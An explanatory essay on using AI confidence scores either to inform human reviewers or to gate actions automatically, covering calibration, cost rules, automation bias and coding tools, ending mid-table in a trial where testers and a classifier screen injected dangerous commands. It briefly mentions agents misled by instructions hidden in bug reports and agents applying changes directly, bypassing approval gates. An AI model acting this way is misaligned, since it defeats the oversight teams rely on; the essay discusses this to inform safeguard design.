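# Should a model's displayed confidence inform human review or enforce automated gates?

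## What a confidence score is and the two uses it can have

A confidence score is a number or label that gives an AI system's own estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Image classifiers and spam filters have long produced such scores. Language models now produce them too, and software agents that run on those models can attach one to a proposed action, such as paying a refund, running a command or deleting a file. An organisation can show the score to a person, who then decides the case, or set a rule under which the score alone determines whether the output takes effect.

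Take an online shop whose customer-service agent can propose refunds. A customer writes that a parcel arrived damaged and attaches two photographs. The agent proposes a full refund with 90% confidence.

In advisory use, the proposal appears on an employee's screen with the 90% beside it. The employee opens the photographs, perhaps notices that the label on the box belongs to a different order, and approves or rejects the refund. The score may speed up the review, and it may lead the employee to skip the photographs, but a person still decides every case, whatever the score.

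An automated gate applies a rule that the shop wrote beforehand, such as paying any refund with a confidence of 85% or more (the threshold) and sending the rest to staff. This refund has a confidence of 90%, so the gate pays it and nobody opens the photographs. At 80%, the gate would have sent it to the employee, a step known as deferral. Gates can also block proposals, for example by cancelling every one under 30% without human review. The gate still relies on human judgement because somebody chose the threshold, but that person chose it for all refunds at once, without considering this parcel.

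### Where the number comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of estimating a language model's confidence and sorts them into three families: those that read the model's internal probabilities, those that ask the model, and those that compare repeated answers.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). When the permitted answers form a short list, the probabilities of those answers can serve directly as confidence. Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026), in *GLiDE*, describe a model for such choices and illustrate it with a damaged parcel much like the shop's: a refund gets 0.64, a replacement 0.21, escalation 0.11 and a request for more information 0.04. The model's choice is therefore a refund and its confidence 64%. Free text offers no such list. One common measure there is an average over the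 whole answer, for which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives the formula

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln \ell_i\right)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th of the answer's $m$ tokens, given what came before it. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.74. The trouble is that a token can be improbable merely because the same thought has many wordings. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, regard the average as a signal of fluent text and a poor probe of confidence. Commercial providers also often withhold token probabilities from their customers.

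Anyone with a text interface to a model can ask it for a confidence score. The prompt either requests a percentage along with the answer or presents the finished answer and requests the probability that it is right. The reply is generated text, so it depends on how the request is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept two models' answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for the confidence again, once in a paraphrase and once as the probability of being wrong. The scores moved by only 0.04 to 0.08 on average, but 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. The difference between 0.78 and 0.82 matters little to an employee reading the score, but at a gate with that threshold it determines whether anybody looks at the case.

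Measuring agreement among repeated answers takes more computing. The system answers the same question several times, and the share of the most frequent answer becomes the score. If nine of ten runs propose a refund, the confidence is 90%. This works badly when the runs repeat the same mistake. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per question, and all three agreed with the wrong answer on four of the nine questions DeepSeek Flash got wrong and two of the eight Claude Sonnet 5 got wrong.

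The families rank differently in different experiments. On multiple-choice questions, with open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement and then stated percentages. In the trivia experiment, stated percentages did better than agreement for both models. That experiment contains only 17 errors, and the models and questions differ between the two studies, so neither ranking deserves much weight as a general rule. It is clearer that a 90% from one method is not interchangeable with a 90% from another. A team that changes its model, prompt or method therefore changes its gate, even if the threshold stays at 85.

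A score can also be a word or phrase. Terranova and colleagues showed hedged answers in seven languages to native speakers and asked for the lowest and highest confidence each wording might express. The average gap between the two ranged from 22 percentage points in Italian to 29 in Hindi, and Japanese speakers read the most certain phrases as weaker than speakers of the other languages did. A "high" on a reviewer's screen is therefore rather imprecise. A gate that accepts everything labeled "high" avoids this ambiguity, but it also treats all those cases alike.

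### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. For example, nine in ten proposals scored at 90% should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' absolute values.

Suppose the shop reviews ten refund proposals and finds that seven were right and three wrong. One version of its agent, the flat scorer, gave all ten a confidence of 70%. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the three bad refunds. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant confidence of 0.6. Another version, the sorting scorer, gave 95% to each of the seven right proposals and 85% to each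 of the three wrong ones. Its scores separate the two groups perfectly, but anyone who took them literally would expect about nine of the ten proposals to be right.

| | Seven right proposals | Three wrong proposals | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat scorer | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sorting scorer | 95% | 85% | 0.29 | 1 |

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the cases into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

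$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin $b$, $N$ the total number of cases, $\text{acc}(b)$ the share of correct outputs in the bin and $\text{conf}(b)$ its mean confidence. With bins ten points wide, the sorting scorer's cases fall into two bins. The seven cases at 95% were all correct, a gap of 0.05, and the three at 85% were all wrong, a gap of 0.85. The ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. This figure depends partly on the choice of bins, and a single bin from 80% to 100% would give 0.22. ECE also doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low. The sorting scorer's mean confidence is 92%, but only 70% of its outputs were correct, so overall it shows overconfidence, meaning that stated confidence is higher than the share of correct outputs. Its scores on the seven good refunds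 were nevertheless slightly too low.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn correct output has a higher score than a randomly drawn incorrect one. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is a certainty. It depends only on the order of the scores, and as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, adding the same number of points to every score does not change it. The open models evaluated in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) discriminate strongly, but their calibration error stays high.

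The two properties matter differently to the two uses. An employee who sees 85% on a bad refund is misled about it, and good ranking helps only if the employee has seen enough of this agent's scores to know that 85% is low. A gate with its threshold at 90% would have paid the seven right refunds and held back the three wrong ones. Bad calibration does no harm to a gate if someone sets the threshold by checking past outcomes, but it does if someone takes the scores at face value. For example, a manager who can tolerate one error in five, and therefore sets the threshold at 80%, pays all ten refunds, including the three wrong ones. With the flat scorer, no threshold helps, because any gate pays either every refund or none.

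Miscalibration is also the easier defect to repair. Given enough checked cases, the shop can relabel the scores so that they match the record, and a relabelling that keeps their order leaves discrimination as it was. It follows that recalibration cannot improve a simple gate whose threshold already comes from outcomes. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, found as much with a model that traces blood vessels in images of the retina: a standard rescaling of its probabilities did not improve the choice of pixels to defer to a person. (The rescaling barely altered the calibration error either, so the arithmetic is better support here than the experiment.)

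### What a threshold buys

Two quantities describe a gate that accepts outputs above a threshold $\tau$. Coverage is the share of cases that the gate settles without a person, and selective error is the share of those settled cases that are wrong:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_j\ge\tau]$$

$$\text{selective error}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[c_j\ge\tau]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{output } j \text{ is wrong}]}{\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}[c_j\ge\tau]}$$

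Here $c_j$ is the confidence in case $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score discriminates between correct and incorrect outputs, also lowers selective error.

Allahyar and colleagues report how their decision model performed on a public leaderboard's test questions at different confidence thresholds. With no threshold, 81.5% of its answers were correct. A threshold of 0.8 kept 68% of the answers, of which 95.0% were correct, and a threshold of 0.9 kept 56%, of which 97.4% were correct. At these rates, a gate at 0.9 would settle about 560 of 1,000 cases automatically and get about 15 wrong, and no reviewer would see those errors. The other 440 cases would go to people and would contain about 170 of the model's 185 mistakes. Reviewers behind a gate therefore see a different mix of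 cases from reviewers who see everything. *READY or Not* (2026), which analyses such policies for AI agents in companies, warns that the cases a gate sends to people may be systematically harder, so human accuracy may change with the threshold. An organisation that measures its staff's accuracy on ordinary cases cannot assume the same accuracy on deferred ones.

When a confidence score discriminates poorly between correct and incorrect answers, reducing errors means withholding more correct answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 has to withhold 52% of its correct answers to bring errors down to 5%. At a gate, those correct answers would go to reviewers. According to the same paper, published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, though Meyer and colleagues measured 0.94 and 0.96 for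 stated confidence on their trivia questions.

The reject option, which lets a classifier decline a case, goes back to Chow (1970). Chow's rule accepts the most probable answer only when its probability is above a threshold, which depends on how much worse an error is than a review. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that the derivation assumes the system knows the true probabilities. In real problems it usually does not, and Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. Chow's result therefore justifies gating on correct probabilities, but confidence scores have not yet been shown to be correct probabilities.

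### How people go wrong with advice

Having a person decide every case removes the unseen errors above the threshold but introduces errors from automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output without weighing the evidence against it. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission when they act on a wrong recommendation.

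Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how correct and incorrect alerts affect prescribing errors. They had 120 medical students prescribe from lists of medicines in a simulated system, and each list contained one dangerous prescription. Without computer support, the students missed the danger in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8.3%. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one, the students missed the danger in 77.8% of scenarios and left out the safe drug in 64.3%, compared with 7.4% without support. They had been warned that alerts were occasionally wrong, and they could check a drug reference in the system. The participants were students and the alerts carried no confidence score, so the figures don't show how a displayed 90% would affect an experienced reviewer. However, *Complacency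 and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, finds automation bias in experts as well as novices and concludes that training and instructions do not prevent it.

Researchers who study human decisions with AI use "over-reliance" to mean accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and "under-reliance" to mean rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure these and found that 20 of them used novices. Definitions vary. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) records the person's own answer before showing the advice, and counts over-reliance only when someone who was right switches to the system's wrong answer. An employee who follows the system's advice to pay the bad refund, but would have paid it anyway, has over-relied under the broader definition but not under this one.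 The narrower definition measures the harm caused by the advice, while the broader one measures how many of the system's errors people accept.

Under-reliance is studied as algorithm aversion, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes as the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. The same employee can trust the 90% score too much until it is conspicuously wrong, then ignore it even when it is right.

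### Between advice and gate

Many systems fall between informing human review and enforcing an automated gate. For example, a score can order a queue of proposed refunds so that staff review the least confident ones first. If staff finish the queue every day, a person still decides every case. If they run out of time and the remaining refunds go out anyway, the score is acting as a gate, with a threshold that nobody chose and that varies with the day's workload.

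A score can also determine how much review a case gets. The shop might let one employee approve proposals above 90% at a glance and require two employees to examine anything under 60%. Maganti's scheme for medical images similarly flags some predictions for a second look, a middle step between accepting them and handing them entirely to a person. When review is allocated this way, errors with high scores are likely to get the least of it.

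A default that a person may override comes closest to an automated gate. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a sufficiently high score marked a call as a "mandatory screen-in", meaning it should be investigated. The worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval. People formally decide all such cases, but how much control they have depends on how hard it is to override the default, which may take one click or a supervisor's signature.

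### Confidence is not risk

The hotline's number was a risk score, an estimate of how likely or how serious a bad outcome is, rather than a confidence score in the sense used so far. The shop's 90% concerns only whether a refund is the correct response, not what happens if it isn't. A 90% attached to a €20 refund therefore calls for different handling from a 90% attached to the permanent deletion of a customer's records. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) separates confidence from risk in its rule that an agent should stop and ask a person when the probability of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when its cost exceeds a set budget. Under that rule, an irreversible action goes to a person even if the agent's confidence is 99%.

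Risk and confidence scores are easy to mix up in yes-or-no questions because one can be computed from the other. If a model estimates a 3% chance of fraud, the risk is low and the confidence that the claim is honest is 97%. At 50%, the risk is considerable and the confidence is at its lowest. Whether a high score should send a case to a person therefore depends on whether it measures risk or confidence.

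Risk scores also often concern the future, which changes what a reviewer can contribute. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle find out the truth, from prognostic tasks, where some uncertainty always remains. They observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in prognostic ones. The shop's employee can check the photographs to see whether the parcel was damaged. A hotline worker may have information about a family that the model lacks, but cannot check the score against events that haven't happened yet.

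## Coding tools that show confidence and coding tools that act on it

Coding is a good place to compare the two uses of confidence because a programmer can usually test a proposed change to a program, while a hotline worker cannot check a prediction about a family. Two companies took different approaches in 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers a scanner that rated its confidence in each security flaw it reported and left every repair to a person. GitHub, where software teams keep their code, lets an agent's own confidence rating determine whether some of its changes take effect without review.

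### Claude Security

Anthropic launched its scanner, originally named Claude Code Security, in February 2026. It checks a company's code for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) and drafts patches to fix them. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), Claude first re-examines each finding and tries to disprove it. The findings that survive get a severity rating and a confidence rating. The confidence rating is there, according to the announcement, because such flaws are difficult to judge from source code alone. A developer must approve each patch before it takes effect.

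The severity rating concerns how much damage the flaw could do, while the confidence rating, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026), concerns whether the vulnerability is real. A security team can use both to decide what to read first. If the team doesn't get through the whole list, a real flaw may stay in the code, but no patch goes in without review.

People approve the patches, but software alone discards findings that fail verification, so analysts never see a real flaw that Claude wrongly rejects. Anthropic also offers a plugin that runs scans inside a customer's programming sessions and can check lists of findings from other scanners. Anthropic advises users to read the rejected findings themselves, because the check is more likely to reject a real flaw if the list describes it in only a few words. The plugin never applies patches automatically, but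 a customer can set it up to block a merge, the step that adds a proposed change to the main code. Blocking a merge is also an automated decision, although a mistaken block delays a change rather than producing a faulty program.

Anthropic retired the earlier version of the hosted product on 23 November 2026. The company's current help page, *Use Claude Security*, lists a severity, the evidence and a passage headed "Why Claude believes it" for each finding, but no confidence rating. The plugin's reports still include one. An explanation gives a reviewer specific steps to check, which a bare "high" does not. But the system that reports a flaw also writes its explanation, and it can write a fluent justification for a flaw that isn't there.

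### GitHub's issue automations

An issue is an entry in a software project's to-do list, such as a bug report or feature request. Somebody has to label each issue, assign it to a programmer and close duplicates and spam. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that agents doing this work would rate each change as high, medium or low confidence and record a reason. Changes rated at or above the project's threshold take effect immediately. The rest wait in a panel, where a person can accept or decline them individually or all at once.

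GitHub's *About rationale, confidence, and approvals for issues* describes four automation levels:

| Level | Takes effect without review | Waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | Nothing | Every change |
| Cautious (the default) | High-confidence changes | Everything else |
| Balanced | Routine, clear-cut changes | Anything ambiguous |
| Full automation | Every change the agent has not flagged as uncertain | Changes flagged as uncertain |

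A team that keeps the default settings therefore has an automated gate with its threshold at "high". The team can still tell the agent to only suggest a particular kind of change, which then waits for review even at high confidence.

The gate covers labels, types, other fields, assignees and the closing of issues, but not code that an agent writes. GitHub also warns that approvals are "a workflow convenience, not a security control". An agent with permission to change issues can apply a change directly instead of proposing it, so the gate can catch doubtful work only from an agent that follows the procedure. To contain an agent that malfunctions or that an attacker has misled, for example with instructions hidden in a bug report, GitHub tells teams to restrict the agent's permissions.

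GitHub's Copilot reviewer comments on pull requests, which are sets of changes that a programmer proposes to merge. *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that it would also assess whether each pull request is ready for approval. This assessment is advisory by default. An administrator can make Copilot's approval count towards the number required for a merge, and can limit this to certain files. For example, a team could accept Copilot's approval for documentation but not for code that handles payments. The limit depends on what an error would damage, not on a confidence score.

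### The argument for advisory use

A wrong label on an issue is a nuisance, whereas a wrong patch can break a product, so the two companies' choices are compatible. The case for keeping confidence advisory is more general, however. It has five premises:

1. The system grades its own work.
2. The score leaves out context and the cost of an error.
3. Some actions cannot be undone.
4. A gate repeats one mistake at scale.
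5. Someone must answer for the decision.

The conclusion is that a person should decide each case, with the score as one piece of evidence.

When an agent scores its own proposal, the misunderstanding that made the proposal wrong can also make the score high. According to *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), an agent's confidence helps a reviewer judge whether a recommendation is correct, since a low score suggests a mistake. It is less useful for deciding whether to permit a high-risk action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it rated as wrong. For permissions, AWS recommends signals from outside the agent, such as policy checks and detectors of unusual behaviour.

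One answer to self-grading is to use a separate grader. Anthropic's security-guidance plugin, which reviews code as Claude writes it, gives the review to a separate Claude call with a fresh context. This keeps the earlier reasoning from influencing the review, but both calls may use the same model and so may miss the same problems. A better answer is to test the self-assigned ratings. If a team checks a few hundred past changes and finds that those rated "high" were nearly always right, it matters little who assigned the rating. If they were often wrong, the rating will mislead a reviewer as well as a gate. AWS warns that reviewers over-trust high scores when nobody explains what the scores mean.

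Missing context is easiest to see in security work. Claude writes a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how, from the code. Anthropic's help page acknowledges that Claude can therefore miss how the company has deployed the software and which risks it has accepted. A flaw that would be serious on a public website may be harmless on a machine that no outsider can reach. An organisation can supply much of this context in advance. It can correct the threat model, exclude some files from automation and require a higher score where errors would do more harm. But it can't supply facts that nobody anticipated, such as the label from a different order on the damaged parcel. A person may notice that label, but only by looking at the photographs.

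The strongest argument for requiring human review is that some actions can't be reversed. AWS suggests that some of these may justify human sign-off even after an automated policy check has passed. But this argument only supports keeping automated gates away from irreversible actions, and GitHub's gate mostly handles changes that a person can reverse in seconds. Someone still has to notice an error before it can be reversed. If an agent wrongly closes a bug report, the customer who sent it may be the only person who knows, and may not bother to write again.

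A reviewer who misreads a certain kind of bug report affects only the reports they review, while a gate with the same defect affects every report of that kind. But the gate's error is easier to find and fix because it is consistent. Checking a sample will expose it and changing one rule will stop it, whereas different reviewers' lapses may not share a cause. Human reviewers are also not fully independent of each other once they all see the same advice. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, false alerts led most of the students to make the same omission.

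Someone can be accountable for a set of cases without deciding each one. The manager who chose a threshold can answer for it, and GitHub's record of reasons lets others see what an agent changed and why. A reviewer who clicks "Accept all" on forty suggestions is formally responsible for all of them but has hardly decided any. Still, being the named approver gives someone a reason to look at today's cases, which a threshold chosen months ago does not.

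All five premises face the objection that reviewers' time is limited. Anthropic introduced its scanner by pointing out that there are too many vulnerabilities and too few people to deal with them, and GitHub promises that its users will review only the changes most likely to need it. A team that insists on deciding everything may only glance at each case. The argument also depends on people catching what the score gets wrong, and none of the premises shows that they would. The choice between the two uses depends on how often reviewers catch these errors, which should be measured. Researchers have, for example, counted how often people approve the prompts that coding agents show them.

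### A rule for when review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the chance that an output is right, $L$ the loss if a wrong one takes effect, $c$ the cost of one review, and $r$ the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer misses. Without review, the expected loss per case is $(1-p)L$. With review, the organisation pays $c$ every time and still suffers the errors that get past the reviewer, for a total of $c+(1-p)rL$. Automation is cheaper when

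$$(1-p)L < c+(1-p)\,r\,L$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$(1-p)\times L\times(1-r) < c$$

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. If that is less than the review costs, the organisation should automate.

Suppose a wrong change costs a software team €200 and a review costs €5 of a programmer's time:

| Chance the output is right | Share of errors the reviewer misses | Loss prevented by review | Cost per case without review | Cost per case with review | Cheaper |
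|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | €7 | €10 | €8 | Review |
| 95% | 60% | €4 | €10 | €11 | Automation |
| 85% | 60% | €12 | €30 | €23 | Review |

In the first case, a fairly careful reviewer is worth the €5, but if the reviewer misses 60% of the errors, the team does better to automate. However, if the agent is overconfident and is right only 85% of the time when it states 95%, even this poor reviewer is worth paying for. The case for automation in the second row therefore depends on the agent's true accuracy and the reviewer's miss rate, and the agent's score includes neither.

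The rule favours automation more as reviewers get worse, which makes sense only if the reviewers cannot improve. At 95% accuracy, careful review costs €8 per case, less than either automation or careless review. A team that finds its staff approving everything should ask whether they can review more carefully before it replaces them with an automated gate.

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even accuracy:

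$$p^{*}=1-\frac{c}{L(1-r)}$$

In the example, this is 96.4% with the careful reviewer and 93.75% with the careless one. It applies to each case or narrow group of cases, not to the average of everything a gate lets through. The relevant $r$ is also the miss rate on cases with similar scores. If a displayed 98% makes reviewers less attentive, they will miss more errors in those cases than their overall record suggests. Showing the score can then weaken the review that advisory use relies on.

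The rule assumes that reviewers never reject a correct output, but in practice they do. If they reject a share $f$ of correct outputs and each rejection costs $G$, the right side of the rule becomes $c+pfG$. For the careful reviewer at 95% accuracy, if 5% of correct changes are rejected at a cost of €50 each, review costs about €7.40 per case in total and prevents a loss of €7, so automation is slightly cheaper. Under-reliance can therefore change the decision in a close case. In security work $G$ may be large, because a developer who rejects a correct patch leaves a vulnerability unfixed.

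Small errors in $p$ add up. If 700 changes pass a gate at a stated 95%, the team expects 35 to be wrong. If the true figure is 85%, 105 are wrong, and they cost €21,000 instead of €7,000. Reviewing all 700 would cost €3,500. At 95%, the careless reviewer would catch 14 errors and save €2,800, less than the review costs. At 85%, the same reviewer would catch 42 and save €8,400. The gate doesn't record which changes were wrong, so the team can't learn the true figure from it. A close check of 100 of the changes would probably find about 15 errors instead of 5, and would cost €500 if it took no longer than ordinary review. The checkers would have to be better than the reviewer in the example, who would find only six of the 15.

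The rule also assumes that a team can always buy another review for €5. A team with a fixed staff can do only a limited number of reviews and has to choose which cases to check. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, address this problem for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether two database entries refer to the same company. Their system automatically rejects cases with a probability below a lower threshold, accepts those above an upper one and sends the rest to people. If the aim is to get as many decisions right as possible, reviewing a case with probability $q$ of "yes" is worth $\min(q,1-q)$. This is highest at $q = 0.5$, so reviewers should start with the cases closest to 0.5 and work outwards until they reach their limit.

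This result assumes calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers. A uniform miss rate reduces the value of every review by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged, but an uneven one can change the order. The analysis in *READY or Not* suggests that reviewers may also find the borderline cases hard. If so, some of their time may be better spent on cases where the system is surer and they can still spot its mistakes. The objective also matters, because Muric and Minton's main formula counts only the true "yes" cases found, and a system could maximise that by accepting everything. A gate needs the version that also counts correct rejections, which they mention as an alternative.

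### When a score is good enough to gate

As with the shop's sorting scorer, a gate can work even when confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose that half of the 700 changes had a stated confidence of 96% and the other half 94%. The team checks them all and finds 7 errors in the first half and 98 in the second. The scores are badly calibrated, since only 72% of the changes rated at 94% were correct, but they still separate good work from bad. Anyone who took the scores literally would automate both halves, because both scores exceed the careless reviewer's break-even accuracy of 93.75%. The error counts instead support a threshold of 95%, which automates the first half and sends the second to review.

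Now suppose instead that 15% of the changes were wrong in each half. The total number of errors is the same, but the score no longer discriminates. With the careless reviewer, the costs for 700 changes are as follows:

| Policy | Score separates good from bad | Score does not |
|---|---|---|
| Automate all | €21,000 | €21,000 |
| Review all | €16,100 | €16,100 |
| Automate at 95% or more, review the rest | €14,910 | €18,550 |

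The €18,550 consists of €10,500 for unreviewed errors, €1,750 for reviews and €6,300 for errors the reviewer misses. The gate costs less than both alternatives only if the score helps separate wrong changes from correct ones. Otherwise it costs more than reviewing everything, and changing the threshold would not help. Teams can use recorded outcomes to correct the error rate a score implies, but this adds no information about which changes are wrong. Better reviewing would save more than the gate does here. If reviewers missed only 30% of errors, reviewing all 700 changes would cost €9,800 in total.

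Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, states exactly when raising a threshold never lowers the accuracy of what passes. For any two thresholds $a<b$, the cases between them must be right no more often than the cases above:

$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid a\le \text{score}<b)\;\le\;\Pr(\text{right}\mid \text{score}\ge b)$$

The proof is that raising the threshold from $a$ to $b$ removes the band between them, which lowers the average only if that band was better than what remains. Doku acknowledges that the condition amounts to confidence meaning what it should. A team can test for it before deployment by sorting past cases into bands by score and looking for a band that did better than those above it. For GitHub's ratings, the team would check that "high" changes were right more often than "medium" ones. Doku found an inversion when scoring visits in an advertising dataset with hand-chosen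 weights, where the low tier led to more purchases than the medium tier. A model trained on the same features put the tiers in order.

Passing the test does not make a gate useful. Doku also sorted 10,000 hospital stays into 12 care pathways, with these results:

| Confidence | Hospital stays | Assigned correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12–0.30 | 5,561 | 23.1% |
| 0.30–0.47 | 2,913 | 35.9% |
| 0.47–0.65 | 869 | 64.8% |
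| 0.65–0.82 | 424 | 86.1% |
| 0.82–1.00 | 233 | 93.9% |

Accuracy rises with each band, as the theorem requires. But if the hospital needed the 93.75% accuracy from the coding example, it could automate only the top band, about 2% of the stays. The score is informative, but the model is too weak to automate much of the work.

A confidence score that has worked well can also become unreliable when the data changes. Doku predicted film ratings and used the number of past ratings as the confidence score. For new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. When Doku trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, withholding a tenth reduced the error from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, which was worse than withholding nothing. Having many past ratings for a film or user helps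 little once tastes have changed. Agreement among five separately trained models was a better score and reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A coding team that reorganises its labels could have the same problem, because its agent might be most confident about the conventions the team has just dropped.

In *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026) examine robots that act when a score is good enough and otherwise fall back on something safer. They trained classifiers to recognise human activities in three datasets and compared seven measures of uncertainty. On first-person video, where the classifier was wrong 36.5% of the time, accepting only the most confident tenth of its predictions reduced the error rate to 19.9%. Switching between two common measures changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. When thresholds were set to accept the same share of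 cases, every measure led to the same decision as the baseline, to act or defer, in nearly 98% or more of cases.

In their simulation, collisions rose from 7% to 35% of runs as the robot acted on its own more often, so the choice of threshold mattered far more than the choice of measure. The simulation is crude, with activity labels mapped arbitrarily onto left, right and straight ahead. The seven measures also all come from the same kind of classifier, so their agreement doesn't show that a language model's stated percentages and its token probabilities would be interchangeable. The advice to spend effort on the threshold is sound anyway, because it follows from the costs. Gaus and colleagues choose it by minimising

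$$J(\tau)=C_{\text{err}}\times\text{Risk}(\tau)\times\text{Cov}(\tau)+C_{\text{def}}\times\bigl(1-\text{Cov}(\tau)\bigr)$$

where $\text{Cov}$ is coverage, $\text{Risk}$ is selective error, and $C_{\text{err}}$ and $C_{\text{def}}$ are the costs of an error and a deferral. This is the cost rule summed over all cases, except that it charges a fixed price for deferral and ignores errors made afterwards. Their simulation shows why that omission matters. When the robot's fallback was to drive straight on instead of waiting, collisions and costs rose substantially. A careless reviewer is a bad fallback in the same way.

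Two of their findings limit where a gate can work. The classifiers' scores ranked errors reliably only once accuracy reached roughly 33%, 58% and 70% on the three datasets. When the researchers presented activities that the classifier had never learned, its uncertainty detected them barely better than chance. A gate tested on familiar cases may therefore pass unfamiliar ones with high confidence. For a coding agent, a sensible precaution is to send new kinds of issue to a person, whatever the score, until the team has outcomes for them.

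### Thresholds set by field

The cost rule also implies that one system may need several thresholds. Reading an invoice, for example, means extracting separate fields such as the supplier, the date and the amount due. Suppose checking a field costs €1 and the reviewer misses 30% of errors. If a wrong amount costs €2,000, automating that field requires an accuracy above 99.9%. If a wrong internal reference costs €10, about 86% is enough. A single threshold for the whole invoice would either let through expensive errors or waste time on trivial ones.

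Microsoft's document-reading service, Azure Content Understanding, gives each supported field a confidence score between 0 and 1. Filcik (2026), in *From extraction to action*, explains that the score comes from a separate model trained for the purpose, because language models are overconfident about their own answers. The service also links each value to the place on the page that supports it, which makes the value easier to check and so lowers $c$. Filcik describes an insurer that used the scores to direct human review and reduced the reviewing burden by nearly 50% compared with earlier systems. Filcik credits this result to calibrating scores on real, representative documents, not to one "magic" threshold. The 50% figure does not measure how many errors the unreviewed fields contained.

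MuleSoft's *Analyzing Documents Using Pre-Built Schemas* describes another document tool, which lets customers set the minimum accepted confidence for each field. *Azure Content Understanding* (Baeke, 2026), a developer's test of Microsoft's service on invoices, advises against relying on confidence alone. Software can also add up an invoice's line items, compare the sum with the total, and send the invoice to a person if they disagree, even when every field scored 99%.

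## What human approval of commands and code catches

The cost rule depends heavily on the share of errors that a reviewer misses. In 2026 Anthropic measured that share for people supervising Claude Code, its programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode the agent stops before most such actions, and the developer approves or rejects each one. The prompt shows no confidence score, but a person decides every case, as advocates of advisory use recommend.

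Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people who have clicked through many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 97 of 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 97 of them. To learn whether people would stop harmful commands, Anthropic had to show them some.

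### The trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

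Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains, a second model called the classifier reviews actions instead of the user. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

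| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
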